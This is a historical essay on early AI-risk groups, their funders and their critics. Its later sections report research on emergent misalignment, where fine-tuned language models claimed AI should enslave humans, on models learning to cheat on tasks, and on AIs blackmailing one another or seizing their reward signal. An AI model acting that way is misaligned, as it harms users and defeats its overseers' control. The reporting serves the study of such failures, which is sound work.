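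### Where Musk's money went

Musk gave the $10 million for a worldwide research programme, and the institute offered about $6 million of it in a first competition. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and the institute funded 37 projects.

The winners included three projects on how an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do, one led by Russell at Berkeley and another by Owain Evans at Oxford. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI that explains its decisions to people, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University worked on AI that notices when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Other grants paid for research on the economic effects of AI and on human control of autonomous weapons. Another went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge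 policy centre led by Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, so one of Tallinn's groups was helping to fund the other.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the funder added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. Its staff, with advice from Dario Amodei, judged that $6 million would leave good proposals without money. Musk's gift also required the institute to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years. A one-year project costing $100,000, for example, would use that amount from the first year's money and leave the same amount unclaimed in each of the next two years. Only a set of three-year projects could use the whole sum. Open Philanthropy paid for shorter projects and persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

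The competition was run by volunteers in a hurry, and it had flaws. The institute advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, so some applicants wondered whether a long proposal was worth writing. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy also found fewer very strong first-round proposals than the institute had led it to expect, and noted that the institute had a reason to sound positive because it was asking for money. Open Philanthropy's staff had personal or professional ties to many applicants. It disclosed these in detail and was satisfied that the judges favoured neither academics nor the existing AI safety groups.

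Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. This was a serious gap, because deep learning was already the most exciting part of the field and later produced the systems that people now worry about. But funding research on learning human preferences turned out to be a good choice. Paul Christiano, who led another of these projects, later helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, though nobody can say how much a small grant contributed to that.

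### Whether 2015 made AI safety respectable

Supporters often credit the Puerto Rico conference with making AI safety a respectable subject. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls it "a landmark event" and lists research groups on the effects of AI that started in the following years, including OpenAI, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre. Belfield works at the Cambridge centre. The list does not show that the conference led to these groups, and it includes one on fairness in machine learning that began in December 2014, a month before the conference.

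Attention was already growing before the conference. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of wider interest to 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and both Musk and Hawking spoke publicly about the danger. Mainstream computer scientists had also set up their own projects on the long-term effects of AI, including a panel in 2008 and 2009 and a hundred-year study at Stanford.

Progress in AI itself probably mattered more than any of this. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* links the new anxiety to self-driving cars, which had covered nearly two million miles on public roads, and to robots that could walk on two legs. The institute's own survey opens with successes in speech and image recognition, many due to deep learning, and describes each small improvement as now worth large sums of money. Karnofsky had noticed that people who worked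 on AI feared looking unserious, and that fear is much weaker when the technology is visibly improving every year.

AI safety would almost certainly have become respectable without the conference, perhaps a year or two later. The institute contributed a list of problems and the money to work on them, at a time when people were ready to listen. A professor who was privately worried in 2014 had few places to apply for funding. Few of the grants were for deep learning, which suggests that safety became acceptable in other parts of AI before it did in deep learning, the part that mattered most.

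The Cambridge centre has a weaker claim to credit for the change in attitude. Price told Hebden in 2015 that the change was "partly thanks to CSER". By then the centre's founders had talked to a lot of people, but it had not yet hired its first research team.

### The Cambridge centre and governments

After 2016 the Cambridge centre put much of its effort into advising governments. Cambridge's 2021 impact case study lists the results the university was proudest of. British universities write these studies for a national assessment that helps decide their funding, so they have a strong incentive to claim as much as they can.

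The clearest success was in the British Parliament. In 2018 researchers connected with the centre published a paper proposing an all-party group of MPs and peers to speak for future generations. They then helped set it up and ran its office for the first year. The group's coordinator said it would not exist without their research. The group later supported a campaign for a law to protect future generations, though such groups cannot make law themselves.

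Two other claims in the case study are less convincing. In 2018 the centre and the Future of Humanity Institute published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended more caution in publishing research that criminals or hostile states could exploit. The case study attributes OpenAI's decision to hold back some of its results early the next year to this report. But OpenAI staff were among the report's authors, so the company may already have favoured such caution. The case study also credits the centre with Partha Dasgupta's work at the Vatican. Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, helped to organise a workshop there in May 2014 and urged the Pope to speak about climate change. He was an adviser to the centre, but it had no research team at the time, and he was eminent enough to get a hearing without its help.

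Ó hÉigeartaigh called AI "something of an x factor" in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the centre's largest early project. He did not think current systems could cause a global catastrophe, and hardly any of the experts he knew expected AGI within 20 years. Given that view, it made sense to treat AI as one danger among several. The Oxford institute that helped to start the centre has since closed, but the centre remains open and still covers the whole range of risks.

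### From a call for research to a ban

The Boston group also began with several causes. In 2016 it planned a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 towards the group's general costs but doubted that the campaign would change nuclear policy. It pointed out that the institute had brought attention and credibility to AI risk, and that other causes might not need them. Recruiting eminent scientists could add little to the campaign against nuclear weapons, because such scientists had been warning about them since 1945.

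The institute held a second AI conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017. It produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2018 the institute gave a second round of grants, totalling $2 million, to ten researchers, this time specifically for work on the safety of AGI.

In 2021 the institute received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The gift was more than 90 times the total of the institute's first round of grants, and it meant the institute no longer had to please other donors. Its reputation suffered in January 2023, when a Swedish magazine revealed that it had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with a far-right newspaper. Tegmark said the institute had withdrawn the offer as soon as its checks showed what the newspaper stood for.

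Two months later the institute published a letter whose signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to step in if they refused. Musk and Bengio both signed. The wording again brought together people with different fears. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more worried about propaganda than extinction, and the head of one AI company signed despite doubting that a six-month pause was the best idea. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper cited in the letter, objected that it treated questionable ideas as settled and ignored the harm AI was already doing. The companies did not pause. Researchers had stood to gain from the earlier request for more research, but these signatories were asking companies to give something up and had no power to make them.

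In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for it. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. Few people would object to waiting for proof of safety, so the 64% may include many who have not considered that such a proof might never come. The 5% is more informative, because it suggests that the companies' present course has very little public support.

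By then the institute was seeking large numbers of supporters as well as eminent ones. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the call for a ban and adds compulsory safety tests for consumer products and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Over a million people had signed it by September. Its backers include a large American teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Also in March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions. Religious leaders, technologists and policymakers attended the institute's 2026 conference in New Orleans.

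The institute now has more than 35 full-time staff, headquarters in California, and offices in Washington, Brussels and London. It still lobbies for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. Its relations with the people who build AI have changed the most. In 2015 it won their support by asking for nothing they opposed, but the ban it now seeks would stop companies including OpenAI, which Musk helped to start eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference.

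## The Foundational Research Institute and the prevention of extreme suffering

The groups in Oxford, Cambridge and Boston mostly assumed that humanity's survival would be good. In July 2013 some effective altruists in Switzerland founded the Foundational Research Institute because they were less sure. They feared that a surviving civilisation might create far more suffering than the world has ever contained, and wanted to work on preventing that before working on preventing extinction.

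Volunteers did all of the Foundational Research Institute's work in 2013, and it spent only $28,422 in 2014, according to *Transparency* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, as the institute is now called. Its central worry came from Brian Tomasik, a data scientist who had written dozens of essays on reducing suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. In Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, he compares settling space to Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child.

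### Suffering-focused ethics

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a list of its publications, the institute used "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering. Most people with such views care about other things too. Many start from what philosophers call the Asymmetry, which *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* describes as a duty not to bring miserable lives into the world, with no duty to bring about happy ones. If that is right, Bostrom's huge totals of happy future lives are a much weaker reason for action, but the prospect of equally many miserable lives is still as strong a reason to prevent them.

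Some philosophers go further. Christoph Fehige held that a frustrated preference is bad, but that creating and satisfying a preference is no better than never creating it. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the institute, proposed "tranquilism", the view that an experience is fine as long as nothing in it bothers the person having it, and that more pleasure would not improve it. Both views imply that an empty universe lacks nothing, which most people find hard to accept.

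The institute's argument doesn't require anything so extreme. It uses an "exchange rate", the amount of happiness someone thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. People find it hard to state their own rate. Someone sitting comfortably at a computer might accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years, but change their mind once the torture began.

### Buying lottery tickets

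David Althaus and Gloor set out the full argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They define s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The argument has five steps:

1. If humanity survives, people or their machines may settle space. An AI that had escaped human control would probably do so too, to gather resources.
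2. Space could support vastly more minds than have ever lived.
3. Some of those minds might suffer, because whoever is in charge makes a mistake, doesn't care or wants them to.
4. Lowering the risk of extinction makes all of these futures more likely, the good and the bad, and often does little to change the mix.
5. People who care a great deal about suffering should therefore try to improve the mix first.

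Althaus and Gloor compare work against extinction to buying lottery tickets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten equally likely tickets:

| Kind of future | Number of tickets | Happiness in each | Suffering in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Terrible | 4 | 0 | 50 |

The average ticket contains 110 units of happiness and 25 of suffering. At an exchange rate of *w* units of happiness per unit of suffering, it is worth 110 − 25*w*. That is 85 for someone who weighs the two equally, but −140 for someone with a rate of 10, who should not want the ticket.

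One of two equally expensive projects replaces a one-percentage-point chance of extinction with an average ticket, which is worth (110 − 25*w*)/100. The other replaces a one-point chance of a terrible future with an empty future, which is worth 50*w*/100. If *w* is 1, preventing extinction is worth more (0.85 versus 0.5). If *w* is 2, preventing the terrible future is worth more (1 versus 0.6). With these numbers, a modest extra concern for suffering changes which project should take priority. The second project has positive value at every exchange rate, so people who disagree about ethics can all support it.

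Althaus and Gloor complained that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts extinction and vast suffering in the same category. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish reply that s-risks do fit the definition, because they would drastically curtail humanity's potential. This is true of the worst cases but not all. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber today's human population more than a million billion times but make up only one in ten billion of everyone alive, and humanity would have fulfilled nearly all of its potential.

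### Whether the future would be that bad

The most common objection is that the future will contain so much happiness that survival is worth the risk. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times more happiness than suffering. One argument for this optimism is that almost everyone wants to be happy and technology has improved many people's lives. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* defends a similar conclusion, assuming that welfare adds up across beings and that creating happy beings is good.

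Althaus and Gloor agreed that there would probably be more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more. But they thought a ratio of a million to one was overconfident, and pointed out that technology has made life worse for farm animals. If someone is 99% sure of the million-to-one ratio but allows a 1% chance that happiness and suffering will be equal, with the same total either way, the expected ratio drops to about 200 to 1. A person with an exchange rate of 10 should still want humanity to survive at that ratio, so this reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it.

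They also suspected that optimism bias and wishful thinking keep people from considering terrible futures. They may be right, but people who spend their careers thinking about suffering could easily be biased the other way.

Other critics regard the scenarios as too speculative to plan around. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks. Althaus and Gloor answered the critics by arguing that only one of the scenarios has to happen. If there are ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. But the routes are not independent, because many of them require that minds running on computers can suffer. If all ten did, and there were a 20% chance that such minds can suffer, the total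 could not exceed 20%, however many such routes were added.

Althaus and Gloor admitted that an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident, but they thought suffering was more likely because people's ideas of what is valuable are complicated and unlikely to be met by chance. They cited evolution, an indifferent process that has produced a great deal of misery in wild animals. It has also produced some pleasure, and nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other.

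### Living with people who want to settle space

Anyone who thinks the future has negative value on average seems to have a reason to welcome extinction, which could alarm others in a small field. The institute responded by advocating cooperation. Tomasik wanted people who care most about suffering to let others pursue their plans for space in exchange for stronger safeguards. Althaus and Gloor urged readers to "complement" efforts to ensure humanity's survival by working on what could go wrong, rather than fight those efforts.

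They reasoned that other people's values may be legitimate, and that people unsure of their own values should want humanity to keep its options open. They also reasoned that two groups that each care about the long term will achieve more by working together than by undoing each other's work. These are good reasons for a small group with few allies, though they depend partly on the other side having something to offer. The policy seems to have helped the idea spread. In 2022, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *S-risk*.

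### Making AI failures less bad

At first the institute spent much of its time asking whether AI safety work as a whole reduces suffering. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) decided that this was the wrong question, because the field was broad enough to contain useful projects whatever the answer. He credited Tomasik with the paper's central idea of looking for "fail-safe" measures, which are meant to at least reduce the resulting suffering if people lose control of an AI.

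MIRI wanted a Friendly AI that would get everything right. According to Gloor, this would require the right people to build the first dominant AI, know how to give it values, know which values to give it, and protect it from unforeseen errors. He hoped others would keep trying, but wanted somebody to work on what would happen if they failed.

He divided bad outcomes into three types:

- The builders control the AI, but they have bad values. They might want to punish people they consider sinners, for example, or not care about minds unlike their own.
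- The builders mean well and nearly succeed. They might tell an AI to fill space with humanlike beings in pleasant conditions, but make a mistake in describing the conditions, so that the beings are miserable.
- The builders lose control completely. The AI probably has no interest in anyone's feelings, but it may create suffering minds as workers, or run detailed simulations of evolution to learn about other civilisations.

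The "near miss" is the most troubling because it means partial progress towards Friendly AI could make things worse. An AI that only maximises paperclips has no reason to fill galaxies with unhappy people. Gloor therefore wanted researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first.

Bostrom's paperclip maker might even be one of the less bad failures, because each computer it builds for another purpose means fewer paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip faces no such trade-off and could use a galaxy's resources to simulate possible threats. Gloor thought that AIs trained by reward might behave this way, because an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal has little left to do except guard it. He concluded that safety work on reinforcement learning was especially valuable.

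One of Gloor's fail-safe proposals was a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that would take over if an AI's main goal failed certain checks. Another was for researchers to test early systems only on goals that would do little harm if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. He acknowledged that it would be hard to choose the checks and to make sure the backup started at the right moment. Both proposals rely on Karnofsky and Yudkowsky's outdated assumption that programmers write down an AI's goal.

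Gloor claimed that almost nobody could object to such measures. That is fair, but people who mainly want humanity to survive gain little from a painless extinction, and in 2016 there were few AI safety researchers to divide between preventing extinction and preventing suffering.

### Threats between machines

The institute gradually came to worry less about indifferent AIs and more about deliberate harm. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor names the institute's main concern as suffering that advanced AI systems create on purpose during conflicts with one another. An AI that doesn't care about people could blackmail one that does by threatening to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets what it wants.

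One proposed defence is a "surrogate goal". The caring AI adds a meaningless goal to its real ones, such as preventing anyone from making a certain kind of metal sphere, and treats threats against that goal exactly as seriously as threats to hurt people. A blackmailer can then threaten to make spheres and expect the same ransom. If the caring AI refuses, a blackmailer who carries out the threat makes spheres instead of hurting people. This works only if the blackmailer believes the new goal is real and has some reason to target it.

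Surrogate goals are one kind of "safe Pareto improvement", the subject of one of the group's two main research programmes. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines these as changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither gains power over the other.

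Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of resources, and each can demand 40 or 60. If both demand 60, they fight, and each ends up with 10. They could agree to take 30 each instead of fighting when their demands clash. As long as neither changes its demands, the agreement can only help.

But the agreement may change what an AI demands. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will demand 60, then without the agreement a demand of 60 brings it (60 + 10) ÷ 2 = 35 on average, so it does better to demand 40, which it is sure to get. With the agreement, a demand of 60 brings (60 + 30) ÷ 2 = 45 on average, so it demands 60 instead. If both AIs reason this way, they clash every time and get 30 each, when they could have had at least 40. The group lists this temptation as an obstacle, along with the fear that accepting such a deal sends the wrong signal and the difficulty of choosing between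 several possible deals. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues published conditions under which each AI would still want to join. An AI could also commit itself too early to a strategy that rules out any such deal.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 and 2026

The group became an independent British charity at the end of 2021 and is now based in London. It had to cut its budget in 2023 because it was short of money. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of the two successors left that August, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). In late 2026, the center's *Team* page listed nine staff, with Tomasik as an adviser.

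The Center on Long-Term Risk announced in its *2025 Plans* that it would put most of its research effort into experiments on language models, partly to build a reputation with AI companies. It had already worked with other researchers on the discovery of "emergent misalignment", which *Nature* published in 2026. Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained language models on a narrow task, writing insecure code. Some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Up to half of the answers were misaligned. In a later experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training only on unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects.

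The finding undermines one of Gloor's assumptions, although a chatbot that talks about enslaving people is still far from a superintelligence that wants them to suffer. In 2016 he expected an uncontrolled AI to take no interest in people's feelings unless its design imitated the brain. Companies instead trained AI on human writing, which includes plenty of cruelty and revenge, and a model can evidently pick up a malicious character from it.

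The centre also helped develop a partial remedy, "inoculation prompting". In one demonstration, researchers trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When they later removed the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but in English. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make it a general habit. In the same way, telling a model to misbehave during training can make it behave better afterwards. Anthropic found that the method also prevents the wider misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat on its tasks. The centre's researchers later reported that prompts similar to the original instruction can still bring out the bad behaviour.

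In February 2026 the centre held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Guests said the ideas needed more clarification, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress as limited by a lack of staff. The centre's experimental team has since narrowed its work to "malevolent AI", meaning AI that would deliberately create suffering if it had the chance.

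The centre still has to work out whether any of this reduces suffering in the long run, and it employs people to study how its projects might backfire. In 2025 Clifton, DiGiovanni and two colleagues published a paper on what altruists should do when they have no idea how their actions will affect the far future. They developed ways to set aside effects that nobody can judge, and concluded that doing so favours helping those who are alive now or will be soon.

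## Shared people, money and assumptions, and what critics made of them

The eight groups shared donors, staff and some basic assumptions, though they disagreed about a great deal. Brian Tomasik, whose essays inspired the Foundational Research Institute, doubted that humanity's survival would be good, but he gave MIRI $26,010. He appears in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists donors of $5,000 or more who wish to be recognised. It also lists Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, at $33,104 and the institute itself at $412,252.

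### Thiel's and Tallinn's money

As of April 2026, MIRI credited Peter Thiel's foundation and Jaan Tallinn with almost equal total donations, $1,627,000 and $1,631,447. Thiel started giving first, at some point between 2004 and 2009 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and MIRI now lists his foundation as a past donor. Tallinn also gave Leverage $100,000, and Thiel gave it several times as much.

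Tallinn spread his money more widely. The Lifeboat Foundation, which gave him an award in 2012, counted him among the Singularity Institute's ten largest donors since 2010. He put about $200,000 into the Cambridge centre when it began, according to doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*. In recent years he has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him and a few other donors. Its recommendations from Tallinn's money for 2021 to 2026 add up to these totals:

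| Group | Total |
|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute) | $2,952,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,662,000 |
| MIRI | $1,661,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | $731,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $182,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $116,000 |

The totals leave out projects that a group only hosted, such as LessWrong, which received $1,055,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality in 2021. Nearly all of MIRI's total comes from a single 2025 recommendation. Tallinn's largest total, about 25 times what the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received, went to the group least sure that humanity should survive, so he was not simply paying people to agree with him.

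Andrew Critch, who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and worked at MIRI. In 2021 the fund recommended $898,000 of Tallinn's money for Critch's research at Berkeley. Even if a rule stops applicants from judging their own applications, the judges may still know them. In 2026 Tallinn, who had helped to fund Leverage at its beginning, gave $21,000 towards Lydia Laurenson's history of the organisation, which investigates how it went wrong. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy, gave $25,000 to the same project.

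### Shared staff and a shared office

Staff and money moved easily between the groups. Salamon, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shulman each worked for two of the groups, and Hesketh-Rowe came to Leverage from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey left Oxford for Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser joined them from MIRI in 2015. Open Philanthropy became MIRI's largest donor, giving $15.9 million, nearly ten times what Tallinn gave directly.

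In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared an office, so people who had joined a movement against poverty worked beside people who studied extinction. Toby Ord belonged to both circles, as a researcher at the institute and a founder of Giving What We Can.

Some of this overlap would be expected in any field with a few dozen specialists. It shows that the groups could influence one another easily, but not that they agreed.

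### From malaria nets to existential risk

Effective altruists compare causes by multiplying three quantities: the value of solving the whole problem, the share of it that 1% more resources would solve, and the percentage by which a donation increases those resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending malaria and preventing an AI catastrophe are each worth 1,000 units. The world spends $2 billion a year on malaria and $5 million on AI safety. Spending 1% more would solve 0.1% of the malaria problem but only 0.01% of the AI problem. An extra $1 million then achieves:

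- Malaria: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05 units
- AI safety: 1,000 × 0.0001 × 20 = 2 units

In the calculation, AI safety comes out ahead by a factor of 40, although progress on it is ten times harder and future people get no extra weight. The whole advantage comes from how few people were working on it.

By the same reasoning, the advantage should shrink as funding grows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. If the field in the example had $200 million a year, another $1 million would increase its resources by only 0.5% and achieve 0.05 units, the same as for malaria. Supporters would then need to argue that the work has become more tractable or that the stakes are larger, and the second argument usually does rely on future people.

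Existential risk joined global poverty as a cause without replacing it, partly because Open Philanthropy funded both. Karnofsky argued in 2016 for "worldview diversification", which means dividing money among several moral outlooks instead of giving it all to the one that seems best. A donor who is unsure how much future people matter can then fund both malaria nets and AI research. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, and it let the movement avoid settling a dispute that might have split it.

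A scholarly abstract that blakestacey reposted on a discussion forum describes the movement's embrace of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously, as only "seemingly sudden". Outsiders often thought the movement had changed its mind overnight, which the abstract calls a misunderstanding. The early overlap in people supports the abstract's account, since Ord was writing philosophy with Bostrom before he launched Giving What We Can. But he did so openly, so the overlap is poor evidence that work on poverty was ever a cover for another agenda.

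### How the groups differed

The table describes the groups as they were around 2015, except where it gives another date.

| Group | Theory of change | Expected route to AGI | Main audience | Readiness to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Solve the mathematics of Friendly AI before anyone builds AGI | A program that improves itself, perhaps after a jumble of machine learning | Mathematicians and rationalists; the public since 2023 | Open at first; mostly private research from 2018 |
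| Future of Humanity Institute | Open new academic subjects and hand them on | Several, including AI and brain emulation | Academics, later AI companies and governments | Books and journal papers |
| Leverage Research | Understand the mind, then produce far more capable people | None stated; it rejected AGI as too risky | Recruits and a few rich donors | Secretive from 2012; it publishes its newer historical work |
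| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Find the measures that most reduce all risks together | A "seed AI", by any of several designs | Officials and risk professionals | Open |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Train capable people to reason better | No official view | Young technical people and effective altruists | Published its studies, but withheld some information about how it worked |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Make the subject respectable, then advise governments | No agreed route | Academics and governments | Open |
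| Future of Life Institute | Use scientists' standing to direct money and opinion | Ordinary AI research that keeps improving | AI researchers; the public since 2023 | Open |
| Foundational Research Institute | Make the worst outcomes less likely, whoever builds AGI | Several, including AI trained by reward | Effective altruists and safety researchers | Mostly open |

MIRI and Leverage became secretive for similar reasons, fearing that other people would misuse a powerful discovery. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the discovery is as powerful as it looks.

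### How closed the circle is

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors open *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with an imaginary computer science student. The student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds like-minded people on web forums, joins an AI company and spends free time reading safety research on the same forums. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that such overlapping groups have become a single "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that hold it together: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Prizes can draw in newcomers, but the funder decides what question they work on.

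This approach can explain how a community sustains itself, but it can't show whether the community is more closed than others. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so the critics' field is nearly as closed. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

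The divide may be less sharp than those figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in their network as having used terms from both fields. They also left out preprints, and so missed much of what the older groups' successors write.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating AI safety as one community. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a practical problem that has little to do with extinction. But "robust" was one of their search terms, which would bring in many such papers, and they did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Their review shows that many people work on AI safety outside the network the early groups built, but we can learn little from it about the people inside that network.

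Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, describes that inner network as a few buildings in a few cities, where funders, researchers and AI company staff are often close friends or partners. People there gave one good reason for avoiding journals, which was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in his field is like three years elsewhere. Other reasons were weaker. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

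There is some evidence that alignment research results aren't checked enough. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for an independent replication, outside audit or similar test of the main claim in ten alignment papers, and found none. With so few papers, the true rate of such checks could be as high as 27.8%. One person did all the coding. The study also had no matching sample from ordinary machine learning, so it can't show that alignment research is worse. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously.

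These studies establish shared funding, close friendships and weak outside checks. Critics infer that the closeness has led people to wrong conclusions, but this is harder to show. Transformer cites researchers who compare work on AI "scheming" with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. The comparison is a fair warning, but it can't show that AI researchers have made the same mistake.

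Members of the network do argue with one another. Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed MIRI's research harshly in 2016. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and met more opposition to the standard views than expected. *aog's Shortform*, on LessWrong, distinguishes a camp that wants to stop AI development from one that works with the companies. But people can disagree about what to do without questioning the premises they share, and if they all expect transformative AI soon, they may not notice that this expectation needs defending.

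Publishing in mainstream journals and conferences would not fully solve the problem either. The editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study think the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

### The argument from ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more radical criticism in 2024. Torres, a former longtermist, had earlier written a history of the field with SJ Beard. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI), cosmism (which looks forward to human expansion into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their argument has four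 main steps:

1. These ideologies descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement.
2. The same people and donors support several of them. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that the donors they name include Thiel, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Moskovitz.
3. They share a promise of utopia through technology and a fear of apocalypse.
4. They therefore carry eugenic prejudices into the effort to build AGI, which harms marginalised people and concentrates power.

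*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, adds that people in this movement use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

Historical evidence supports the first three steps. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the transhumanist movement, and the Oxford institute's first large grant paid for work on human enhancement. Bostrom's 1996 email shows that at least one future leader of the field had expressed racist views about intelligence.

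The fourth step is an inference that intellectual ancestry alone can't support. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, yet few people would call nature conservation eugenic because of his involvement. The inference also needs evidence that the old prejudice still affects what people in these groups do.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that some premises are shared. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, which publishes an outline of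 Gebru and Torres's paper, gives a similar caution and adds that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI.

The early groups are evidence for Brennan's point. The Foundational Research Institute feared the expansion into space that the utopians wanted, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute took its methods from engineers who study nuclear accidents. MIRI now wants governments to ban the kind of AI that the ideologies supposedly drive people to build.

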